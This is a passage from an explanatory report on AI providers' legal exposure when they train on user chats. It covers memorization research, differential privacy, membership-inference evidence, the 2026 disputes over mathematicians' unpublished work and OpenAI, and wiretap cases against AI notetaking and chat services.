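A text that appeared once was therefore hard to detect, let alone extract. It could still have a small effect, since models trained on 100 billion tokens answered some exam questions better after seeing them once. Models memorized less when the same texts were part of a larger dataset, and larger models memorized more. Commercial models are larger than Hubble and train on more data, so these results are difficult to extrapolate to ChatGPT or Claude.

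von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, looked for exact repetition. They trained models with three billion weights on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They then gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 32 exactly. Their standard model had at least a 0.1% chance of doing so for 3,279 passages, about 1% of those they tested. Memorizing a passage took more than a few repetitions.

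Fine-tuning can produce stronger memorization because the datasets are much smaller. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI planted four-digit codes in a set of 10,003 banking questions and fine-tuned a model with about 20 billion weights on them. When the code appeared in the user's message, the model learned to copy it from there, and exposure, a measure of memorization, stayed below 1.2 out of a possible 13.3 even after 64 repetitions. When the code appeared only in the answer, exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions.

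That finding is mildly reassuring for the engineer, because her code would be visible in her own message. It also suggests that a privacy filter could backfire. If the filter deleted a secret from the user's message but missed it in the chatbot's reply, the model would have to memorize the secret to predict the reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test real filters, and they warn that canary results may not carry over to other training records.

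Repetition is the main reason not to dismiss the risk. An engineer may paste the same file twenty times while fixing a bug, and a coding agent may reopen it in every session. Unless the provider removes duplicates, one company's code could enter the training data dozens of times. A team that describes the same algorithm in different words might also teach it to the model, since Wei and colleagues found that models could recover personal details after training on many paraphrases of a biography.

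The secret part of a file often appears nowhere else. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to memorize a passage when pieces of it recurred in the fine-tuning data. A model might therefore memorize a company's standard file header before its unusual algorithm.

These experiments suggest that a model is very unlikely to reproduce a single paste word for word, but they provide much less evidence about whether a model can learn an idea. They do not quantify the engineer's risk, because none tested a leading commercial model that had trained on real users' chats.

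If a provider learns about the code only after training, it can delete the chat but cannot easily remove the code's effect on the model's weights. Wei and colleagues tried three methods of making a model forget selected texts, and all three damaged its knowledge of similar texts it was supposed to keep. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026) warns that there is no reliable way to withdraw information from most models. The employer could argue that the provider uses the secret again each time it sells access to the model after receiving a notice letter. The provider could answer that the code's contribution is too slight to count. US regulators have required some companies to delete whole models, but they did so under consumer protection law.

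### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training data can affect a model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single passage. A training method M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding the passage can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a tiny amount δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The training software enforces this bound by capping the size of each passage's gradient and adding random noise to the average, which hides the influence of any single passage.

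Google trained VaultGemma with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 0.00000000011. If a model that had never seen a passage would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a secret number in it, training on the passage could raise that chance to at most 7.5 in a billion, because e² is about 7.4 and δ adds about 0.1 in a billion. Google also gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether the model produced the next 50. Google detected no memorization, but it did detect some in every Gemma model it had trained without differential privacy.

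The guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one secret. The engineer's code would fill at least two passages, which doubles ε to 4 and raises the multiplier to about 55. If the code appeared in ten passages, the multiplier would be about 485 million, and the guarantee would offer almost no protection in practice. To protect its users' secrets, a provider would have to apply the limit to everything a user, or even a whole company, had typed.

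The method also lowers a model's quality. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 40%. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, the scores were 39% and 61%. Gemma 3 has a newer design, so the privacy method may not explain the whole gap. Google's researchers compare VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Few providers would accept that loss of quality in a flagship chatbot, although they could limit the method to fine-tuning on chats.

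Differential privacy would help a provider against claims of both disclosure and use. It makes the model very unlikely to reproduce a passage word for word, and it supports the argument that no single passage contributed much. It would not refute a claim that the provider profited from many passages taken from the same company.

### Proving that one prompt shaped a model

The employer cannot look inside the model, and even the provider may not know which chats affected it. In September 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, according to the newsletter Popular AI (*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, 2026).

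An employer might hire an expert to run a membership test, which estimates whether a model trained on a particular text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to measure how well one of the strongest tests works (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). The test scored below 0.7 under normal training conditions, on the same scale as the Hubble table. It reached 0.74 when they trained a small model on half as much data, passing over it twice. An outsider could not run this version of the test on a commercial chatbot, because it requires training many similar models for comparison.

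Even a positive result would be weak evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that an expert has to know how often the test gives a positive result for a model that never saw the text. Measuring that would require a version of the same model trained without that text, which nobody outside the company can make. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that the tests often flag texts that merely resemble the training data. That is a serious problem for source code, since much proprietary code resembles published code. A provider's lawyer could run the expert's test on similar public files and show the jury the false positives.

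Zhang and colleagues consider canaries much better evidence. A company could put a random number between one and a million in a comment in its source code and keep a record of how it chose the number. A model that had not trained on the code would have a one-in-a-million chance of ranking that number first among the million possibilities. But the canary works only if the model memorizes it, and the experiments suggest that a single paste would rarely be enough, so finding no signal would not prove that the provider had left the code out of training. Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as proof, in which the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

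Without such direct evidence, the employer would have to rely on inference. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* collects cases in which plaintiffs did this successfully in the early stages:

- **Timing.** In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused a former executive's startup of using its code. The startup had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after the executive left. WeRide's expert called independent development impossible in that time, and the federal court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.
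- **Distinctive errors.** In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the same court refused to dismiss a claim because the defendant's software allegedly had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's.

Timing would be weak evidence against an AI provider, because new models improve at many tasks at once. If a chatbot got better at the employer's specialty three months after the engineer pasted in the code, public research could explain the improvement equally well. Distinctive errors would be more persuasive. If the engineer's code contained a misspelled function name and an unnecessary constant, and the chatbot gave both to a stranger, the provider would struggle to find an innocent explanation.

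The best evidence would be the provider's own records, such as lists of the chats it selected and copies of the training data. US courts can order a company to produce these records during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on secured computers. An employer with the same access could search for a distinctive line of its code, which might work even if the provider had removed the engineer's name.

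The employer cannot see the records until discovery, and to get there it must survive a motion to dismiss. Beck Reed Riden cites the law professor John Villasenor's view that a plaintiff cannot simply allege that an algorithm must contain its secret without knowing how the algorithm works. The employer would need something concrete, such as a suspicious answer from the chatbot. It should also ask the provider early to preserve the chat and the training records, because routine deletion could destroy them. In *WeRide*, the judge later ruled against several defendants as a penalty for destroying evidence.

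### What a provider could show in its defense

The simplest defense is a record showing that the chat never entered training. The provider could produce the account's opt-out, the date it stopped adding data to the model, or a log showing that its software rejected the chat. A provider with poor records loses this defense and may have to argue about what its model contains instead.

If the chat did enter training, the provider could show that it removed duplicates and used the chat only once, and describe how it limited memorization. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models from Switzerland, describes a method that leaves some tokens out of the loss, so that the model never learns a passage as one continuous string. In tests, neither the 8-billion-weight model nor the 70-billion-weight model repeated book passages that had appeared up to 128 times in training.

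Such evidence is a good answer to a claim of word-for-word disclosure but a weaker answer to a claim of use, since a model can learn a method without memorizing its wording. Against a claim of use, the provider would do better to show that it had another source, such as a published paper or an older model that could already perform the task. Independent discovery is lawful under the DTSA, and an older model's answers would be strong evidence because the employer's experts could check them.

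The provider could also train a second model without the code and compare the two. This would measure the code's effect most directly, but repeating the training of a leading model would cost far more than most trade secret disputes are worth. The comparison is more realistic for fine-tuning, which takes much less computing power. If the two models performed equally well on the employer's specialty, a jury would have good reason to believe that the code had made no difference.

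## Could researchers sue over unpublished work typed into an AI tool?

In 2026, mathematicians twice asked whether OpenAI had trained its models on their unpublished work. In each case, they had been using OpenAI's tools on an open problem when the company announced that its AI had solved that problem or a closely related one. Nobody has shown that their prompts influenced either result. Unlike the engineer who pasted her employer's code, these mathematicians typed in their own ideas and had accepted the provider's terms themselves.

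### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations, an event they call a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, spent most of a year on related problems. Buckmaster describes the work as a private collaboration that involved neither employer. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and he says they put all their drafts into Codex. On August 15, 2026, they proved a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. These equations are simpler because they ignore a fluid's internal friction.

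On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. In response, they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company's AI agents first solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes, and on September 5 they proved that a blowup can happen under a smooth outside force.

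Buckmaster had written to an OpenAI mathematician on September 3 because of the rumors, and they spoke on September 6. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions or given it access to them. OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He and Alpöge published their Euler proof late on September 7, along with his account of the calls. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone. Scientific American reports that the pair had thought their prompts were private.

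OpenAI announced its proof the next day. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication, or that anyone had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, although it considered this unlikely. OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly and that the two Euler results are not the same. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the difference is smaller for Navier–Stokes, where the company's proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

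On September 9, OpenAI took a firmer position, telling the *New York Times* that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement but mentions no evidence for it, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any. Publishing the date when it stopped adding user data to the model would have helped support the claim.

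The statement is also fairly narrow. It covers two months of Buckmaster's Codex prompts, but not his ChatGPT prompts or any of Alpöge's. The two months start in early July, so they include the August breakthrough but not most of the year the pair had spent on the problem. OpenAI's two statements are therefore consistent if the data it could not rule out came from earlier or from another account.

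The timing and the shared method both have good explanations that do not involve the prompts. The rumor explains why OpenAI started when it did, and the method had been public for some time. Both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster found the overlap suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was using that approach, but 10,000 agents can try many unpopular approaches at once.

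### Andreas Thom's complaint

The other dispute concerns groups, the mathematical structures that describe symmetry. A group is "sofic" if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of it, and mathematicians had long wondered whether non-sofic groups exist. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, includes a construction of non-sofic groups.

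Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden in Germany, had spent months with a colleague discussing closely related ideas with ChatGPT. After the announcement, he emailed OpenAI researchers Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck to ask whether the conversations had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process", according to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* Sellke replied: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

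Thom was unhappy with that answer once he read OpenAI's more cautious statement about Buckmaster and Alpöge. He now thinks Sellke answered only the question about direct access, and he calls the reply dishonest. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom had switched off training on June 29, about a month before the announcement, and that he does not claim to have proof. It adds that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts by September 10.

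Thom is suspicious because the model used the approach he had developed with Gábor Kun, while most experts, he says, favored a different one based on quantum games. OpenAI acknowledged that its result drew heavily on Thom and Kun's earlier work, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge. But the two had published their approach, so a model with access to only the published papers could have used it too.

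### Does a secret proof have economic value?

A trade secret's value has to come from its secrecy, but mathematicians gain most from a proof when they publish it. Their reward is credit, and a court may not count credit as economic value. In *Religious Technology Center v. Wollersheim* (1986), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the Church of Scientology's confidential teachings as trade secrets because the church had claimed spiritual, rather than commercial, harm. In a 1995 case against the internet company Netcom, a federal judge in California accepted that such teachings had economic value because the church earned money from them.

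A researcher could answer that a proof has economic value for the short time before publication, much as a company's product plans do before a launch. Buckmaster and Alpöge have unusually good evidence for this. A $1 million prize was at stake, and OpenAI was willing to spend heavily on the same problem. OpenAI's representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* A draft that shortened such a search could save a competitor a lot of money.

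The evidence is weaker for Thom. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find its August solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its public prices. A judge might doubt that a secret has much economic value if a rival can find it for so little. The same doubt may soon apply to many discoveries in pure mathematics.

Thom might do better at home in the EU. The Trade Secrets Directive also requires commercial value, but according to its introduction, information can have such value if taking it would undermine the holder's "scientific and technical potential". That wording suits a research group much better than the American cases do, although the introduction guides judges without binding them.

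The DTSA also requires that the secret relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. A new method for designing aircraft wings would qualify, but a result in pure mathematics, such as a proof that an equation can break down, might not. California's trade secret law has no such requirement, so a mathematician would probably rely on it instead.

The researcher must also identify something that was still secret. The published strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa does not qualify, and neither does Thom's published work with Kun. Only unpublished work could qualify, such as the steps that took Buckmaster and Alpöge from a rough outside force to a smooth one. If OpenAI's proof used only published work, it did not use the researchers' secrets.

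Typing even a valuable secret into a personal account would probably end its trade secret protection, given the ruling in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. If the pair used a personal account with training switched on, OpenAI could also argue that they consented to the use, and use with the owner's consent is not misappropriation.

Buckmaster says that Alpöge received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. If that person had promised to keep the work quiet and told OpenAI how the proof worked, the pair could have a claim that does not depend on their prompts. A rumor that somebody has solved a problem reveals much less, but it may still lead a company with enough computing power to race for the answer. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, warned that this could discourage researchers from sharing promising ideas, Live Science reports.

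### Breach of contract after an opt-out

Thom opted out of training on June 29. OpenAI was free to train on his earlier chats, which contain the months of work he is worried about. Training on his later chats would breach OpenAI's terms, but those cover only about a month before the announcement. His opt-out also didn't cover his colleague's account, so two people who discuss the same unpublished idea with ChatGPT both have to opt out to keep it out of training.

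OpenAI's phrase "de-identified data derived from their usage" is harder to interpret. Suppose the company does not train on an opted-out chat itself, but uses software to extract a list of techniques from it, without names, and trains on the list. The researcher would say that this is still training on her content, while OpenAI might say that the list is new data and not her content. California courts can resolve a real ambiguity against the company that wrote the contract, which helps the researcher. There is no sign that OpenAI does this with opted-out chats, and it has not explained what the phrase includes. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks what "used to improve model performance" means in practice, and whether a user's partial solution to a famous problem might help somebody else solve it first.

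California law reads a duty of good faith into every contract. A researcher who never opted out could make the broader argument that OpenAI breached this duty by using their drafts to beat them to a result, but the argument would probably fail. OpenAI's consumer terms allow it to use content to develop its services, and in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that a landlord did not violate the duty by doing what the lease expressly allowed.

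A researcher who won would not recover much, because OpenAI's consumer terms cap its liability. The researcher would also have to prove a loss with reasonable certainty, and being second to publish has no obvious dollar value. An arbitrator would probably decide the case in private, so a win would not set a precedent for other researchers.

### An unwritten contract for an idea

California sometimes lets people sue over an idea they pitched without a written contract. In *Desny v. Wilder* (1956), Victor Desny called the film director Billy Wilder's office and described a story about a man trapped in a cave. He told the secretary that the studio could use the story only if it paid him. Wilder later made a film on the same subject, *Ace in the Hole*, and the California Supreme Court let Desny's claim go to trial.

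The court said that a listener who knows an idea is for sale, accepts it on that condition and then uses it may have made an implied promise to pay. Someone who "blurts out his idea" before making a bargain has no such claim, and the court did not say that ideas belong to the people who think of them.

A researcher who types an unpublished idea into a prompt is closer to blurting it out than to offering it for sale. She is asking for help, and no one at OpenAI hears an offer or has a chance to refuse it. Even if she began her prompt with a demand for payment, the chatbot would have no authority to change the terms she accepted, and California courts do not find an implied contract that contradicts a written one on the same subject. She may also want credit more than money, but *Desny* is about payment.

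The doctrine would be more useful for conversations between people. When Buckmaster wrote to OpenAI on September 3, the reply said that details of the pair's work would help the two sides avoid competing, but he did not send any. If he had offered the details on condition that OpenAI pay for any use of them, and OpenAI had accepted them on that basis, he would have had something like Desny's claim. In *Montz v. Pilgrim Films* (2011), the full Ninth Circuit confirmed that copyright law does not block such claims, even though copyright does not protect ideas.

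### Copyright

US copyright law protects the way an author expresses something but does not protect any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". A mathematician owns the copyright in the sentences of an unpublished draft but does not own the theorem or the argument that proves it, so a competitor who writes the same argument in other words has not infringed her copyright.

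A claim over OpenAI's published proofs would therefore need matching text. OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly, and neither Buckmaster nor Thom has accused it of copying his wording. If either claimed that OpenAI had copied his drafts to train on them, the company would argue that its terms gave it permission. That defense would be weaker if he had opted out, and OpenAI would then have to rely on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Before suing, Buckmaster would also have to register his drafts with the US Copyright Office, or at least those whose authors all live in the United States. Thom, who lives in Germany, would not have to register his.

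Academic rules on credit are stricter than copyright law. Taking someone's idea without acknowledging it is plagiarism, even if every sentence is new. In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reported such complaints about the August results. Universities and journals can act on them against their own staff and authors, but the complaints do not give the mathematicians a right to sue.

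### False assurances

If a provider falsely told a researcher that it had not trained on her chats, she might sue for misrepresentation. Under California law, she would have to show that the statement was false, that the provider knew this or had no reasonable basis for believing the statement, and that she reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

Sellke's reply to Thom is the clearest assurance in either dispute. Thom had asked about training as well as direct access, so a court could read "that did not happen" as an answer to both. Nobody has shown that the answer was false, but part of Thom's complaint is that OpenAI gave no basis for it. A speaker who denies something without checking may lack a reasonable basis for the denial.

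Reliance would be harder to prove. Sellke replied after OpenAI had announced the result, so his reply cannot have persuaded Thom to type in the ideas that Thom thinks influenced the result. Thom would need to show that the reply caused some later loss, for example because he kept using ChatGPT for unpublished work. Buckmaster's claim is even weaker. He says OpenAI did not answer his question about training, and he went public the next day, so he did not rely on anything he was told.

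Researchers would have a stronger claim based on an assurance they received before entering the prompt. Suppose a salesperson tells a university laboratory that the company never trains on its chats, and the laboratory uploads two years of results because of that promise. If the promise was false at the time, the laboratory can show that it relied on it when it uploaded the results.

### California's rule against overlapping claims

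California's trade secret law displaces most noncontract claims that rest on the same facts as a misappropriation claim. A researcher with a weak trade secret claim may therefore be unable to rely instead on unjust enrichment (an unfair gain at her expense), unfair competition or breach of confidence. In *K.C. Multimedia v. Bank of America* (2009), a state appeals court applied this rule to claims including breach of confidence and unfair competition.

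The rule can apply even if the information is not a trade secret. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), the court rejected an owner's attempt to avoid the rule by arguing that the information did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Many federal judges in California have agreed, but the state's supreme court has not decided the point. A mathematician could therefore lose a trade secret claim because the proof has no economic value, and then lose an unjust enrichment claim because it is based on the same taking.

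Contract claims survive because the statute expressly preserves them. A claim under *Desny* should survive for the same reason, since it alleges a broken promise. A misrepresentation claim has a reasonable chance if it is based on the lie rather than the later use of the ideas. Buckmaster works in New York, which has no equivalent statute, but OpenAI's consumer terms are governed by California law, and a court would probably apply the California rule to claims closely connected to the contract.

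### How the account decides most of it

The type of account and its settings matter more than the quality of the mathematics. The table assumes a researcher could prove that OpenAI trained on her drafts, which would be very difficult without the company's records.

| Account | May OpenAI train on the drafts? | Best claim if it did |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, training on | Yes | Probably none |
| Personal, opted out before the chats | No, unless she sends the chat as feedback | Breach of contract, usually capped at $100 or a year's fees |
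| Business, default settings | No | Breach of contract, and misappropriation if the drafts are a trade secret |
| Business, opted in to training | Yes | Probably none |

Buckmaster has not said publicly which kind of account he used. Live Science notes that the answer may determine whether his drafts were available for training. He wrote that he paid OpenAI a large bill out of his own research funds, but that does not establish the account type. Developers can run Codex through the API, which comes under the business terms, or through a personal ChatGPT subscription, which does not.

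With a business account, the researcher could rely on OpenAI's written duty of confidentiality, and OpenAI would have trouble denying that it knew the drafts were confidential. She would still have to show that a proof can be a trade secret. If it cannot, she could sue only for breach of contract, with damages limited to the usual cap.

Her employer might also own the work. Many universities leave the copyright in academic papers to their staff but claim inventions, and companies usually claim more. Anthropic, the AI company that employs Alpöge, might argue that his contract covers mathematical work he did with AI, even in a private collaboration. If that is correct, the right to sue over his share of the secret could belong to Anthropic.

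### Lawsuits and policy changes since September

None of the three mathematicians appears to have sued OpenAI as of December 2026. Buckmaster called for an independent investigation, and Thom asked the company to disclose the basis for its denial. Either might learn more from a voluntary answer than from a lawsuit, because a court could dismiss the case before OpenAI had to hand over any records.

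In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In October, another proposed class action challenged the use of young people's chats for training, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. Both cases are at an early stage, and neither concerns unpublished research.

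No provider appears to have changed its policy for researchers since the disputes. OpenAI's default training rules are still those that Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* described in September. Buckmaster's and Thom's main question is whether a company may use what it learns from researchers to compete with them. The terms don't address this beyond their general permission to train.

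## When do privacy and consumer laws make a provider liable?

The engineer's chat history might also contain questions about her antidepressants. These questions have no commercial value, so they cannot be a trade secret, but a provider that mishandles them can still break the law. Privacy laws protect people, and consumer laws punish companies that mislead their customers. Neither requires the information to be commercially valuable or anyone to have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

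Some of these laws also set a minimum payment for each violation, known as statutory damages. Users who sue under these laws avoid the main obstacle to a contract claim, which is that most users cannot prove a loss.

The United States has no general federal privacy law that covers chats, and California's Consumer Privacy Act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. Users who object to what a provider did with their prompts therefore rely mostly on 1960s wiretapping laws written with telephones in mind.

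### What counts as wiretapping

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally using a device to intercept the contents of a communication. Congress extended it to electronic messages in 1986. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is stricter. Its section 631 covers reading messages in transit, and section 632 covers recording confidential conversations.

| | Federal Wiretap Act | CIPA section 631 | CIPA section 632 |
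|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant must have done | Intentionally intercepted the contents of a communication | Read, or tried to read, a message in transit, or helped someone else do so | Recorded or eavesdropped on a confidential conversation |
| Whose consent is a defense | One party's, unless the purpose was a crime or a civil wrong | Every party's | Every party's |
| Can a party to the conversation be liable? | Usually not | Only for helping an outsider | Yes |
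| Minimum damages | $10,000, or $100 a day if that is more | $5,000 per violation | $5,000 per violation |

Under CIPA, a plaintiff can recover three times her actual damages if that comes to more than $5,000.

Under the rule about parties, OpenAI does not intercept the engineer's question when she types it into ChatGPT, because she is writing to OpenAI. If OpenAI later trains on the chat, it may break a promise, but the training is not wiretapping. Section 632 does apply to parties, but it covers only confidential conversations, meaning those that nobody expects to be recorded. A chat is hard to call confidential in this sense because users can usually scroll back through it. In a 2013 case about Gmail, Judge Lucy Koh of the federal court in Northern California dismissed a section 632 claim because people who send email know that it leaves a written record.

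A wiretap claim therefore requires someone outside a conversation to listen in on it, either another company that the provider lets listen to its users or the provider itself listening to a conversation between other people.

Consent is the other main defense, and a privacy policy does not automatically establish it. In *Calhoun v. Google*, a case about Chrome browser data, the Ninth Circuit held in August 2024 that a court must ask whether a reasonable user reading the disclosures would think she was agreeing to the practice. In June 2026 the trial judge let a federal wiretap claim in the case go ahead because Google had not yet shown that users had consented, according to Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026).

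### ChatGPT queries and tracking tools

On May 5, 2026, a ChatGPT user named Saje Lim filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of disclosing users' private information to Meta and Google without their consent (Konnath, 2026). Lim alleged that OpenAI had built code from the two companies into ChatGPT's website (Top Class Actions, 2026). Many websites use such code to measure their advertising. It makes a visitor's browser send information to Meta or Google while the visitor uses the page.

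Lim dropped *Lim v. OpenAI* on May 13, eight days after filing it. The dismissal was without prejudice, so she can sue again. No judge considered her allegations. The date comes from p4sc4l's *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, a ChatGPT-written blog post that refers to the court docket.

Another user, Amargo Couture, filed a very similar suit in the Southern District of California on the day Lim withdrew. PPC Land reports that Couture accuses OpenAI of sending Meta and Google conversation topics, email addresses and identifiers that can be used to track a person across websites. She says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances.

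OpenAI asked the court in July to dismiss *Couture v. OpenAI*. It argued that Couture had consented by accepting a privacy policy stating that user prompts go to vendors and service providers, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (2026). It requested a hearing on October 5, but no ruling appears to be public as of December 2026. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, the argument depends on whether a reasonable reader would take "vendors" to include an advertising company that may be able to link her questions to her Facebook account.

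Couture has a good answer to the rule about parties. In a 2020 case about Facebook's tracking of people on other websites, the Ninth Circuit held that a company does not become a party to a conversation by secretly receiving a copy of it. Under that ruling, Meta and Google would be outsiders, and OpenAI could be liable under section 631 for helping them. The federal claim is harder because OpenAI was a party and agreed to use the tools, so Couture would have to show that the purpose was criminal or otherwise wrongful.

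She must also show that the tools sent the contents of her chats. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the Ninth Circuit distinguished the message a person means to convey from information about it, such as a user ID or the address of the page the person was viewing. A topic like "side effects of antidepressants" would probably count as contents, while a record that somebody opened ChatGPT at noon would not.

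Two rulings by the same judge in Northern California show how much these claims depend on the facts alleged. In September 2025, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed claims that a company selling erectile dysfunction treatment had shared patients' data with Google and Meta, because the plaintiffs gave no facts to support the allegation (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Meta Beat Consumer Lawsuit Over Drug-Data Collection* (2025)). In June 2026, she let a California wiretap claim proceed against the pharmacy company Express Scripts, because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that Meta's tool collected health information while his messages were in transit (Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026)).

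### AI systems that listen to other people's conversations

Plaintiffs have done better against companies whose AI systems process conversations between other people. These are the main rulings so far. Each judge was deciding a motion to dismiss, so none decided whether the company had done what the plaintiff alleged.

| Case | Court and date | What the AI system did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Northern California, February 2025 | Processed customer service calls | California claim proceeds |
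| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Northern California, August 2025 | Took pizza orders by phone | California claims proceed |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Southern California, November 2025 | Analyzed calls to a company | California claim proceeds |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Northern Illinois, January 2026 | Transcribed calls to dental clinics | Federal claim dismissed without prejudice |
| *Thele v. Google* | Northern California, July 2026 | Allegedly had access to users' Gmail, Chat and Meet | All claims dismissed, with leave to amend |
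| *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* | Northern California, August 2026 | Recorded and transcribed online meetings | Main federal, California and Illinois claims proceed |

In the California cases, the judges had to decide whether the AI company was an outsider or a tool of the business that hired it, like a tape recorder. Some judges treat it as an outsider only if it uses the conversations for its own purposes. In *Ambriz*, the judge held that being able to use them is enough, according to Goodwin (2025). The pizza customer in *Taylor*, who thought she was talking to a Domino's employee, alleged that ConverseNow actually used the recordings to improve its AI services (Wilson Sonsini, 2025).

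A chatbot provider could face the same question when another business uses its model. For example, a customer who uses an airline's customer service chat built on OpenAI's API believes she is writing to the airline. A contract that prohibits OpenAI from training on the chats would help OpenAI argue that it is only a tool. A provider that trained on the chats would look much more like ConverseNow.

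In *Otter*, the plaintiffs allege that the company recorded meetings without everyone's consent and used the recordings to train its models. Otter replied that it only provided a service to the person who had turned it on. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the court found it plausible that Otter had kept and used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, which could make it an eavesdropper. Judge Eumi Lee also accepted that recording, transcribing and keeping a private conversation without consent could be an injury in itself (MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026)). She dismissed the computer hacking claims but let the plaintiffs amend them.

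The federal claim in *Otter* survived even though federal law allows recording with one party's consent. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the plaintiffs argued that the rule's exception for wrongful purposes applied because Otter intended to take their conversations for its own profit. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg doubt that this exception will save a similar federal claim against Granola, another notetaking company, because the Ninth Circuit reads it narrowly.

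*Lisota* gives providers a further defense under federal law. The Wiretap Act exempts a communications provider that intercepts messages in the ordinary course of its business. Farley and Saladrigas (2026) explain in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* that the judge applied this exception because RingCentral, the phone company, sold an "AI-powered business communications platform" and could not provide it without listening. He distinguished cases in which companies had used messages for targeted advertising. Training a future model seems closer to advertising, since a provider can transcribe a call without doing so. CIPA also has no equivalent exception that would have protected the companies in California.

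In *Thele*, the plaintiffs objected that Google had switched on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. They listed the kinds of sensitive information that it "could have" seen, but not what it had actually seen or used, and the judge held that they had shown no concrete injury. Wen, a litigator who wrote about the case for a class action blog, expects the reasoning to apply to many AI privacy suits. A user who objects to training would likewise need some evidence that the provider used her own chats, which she may be unable to get before discovery.

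### Misleading users about privacy

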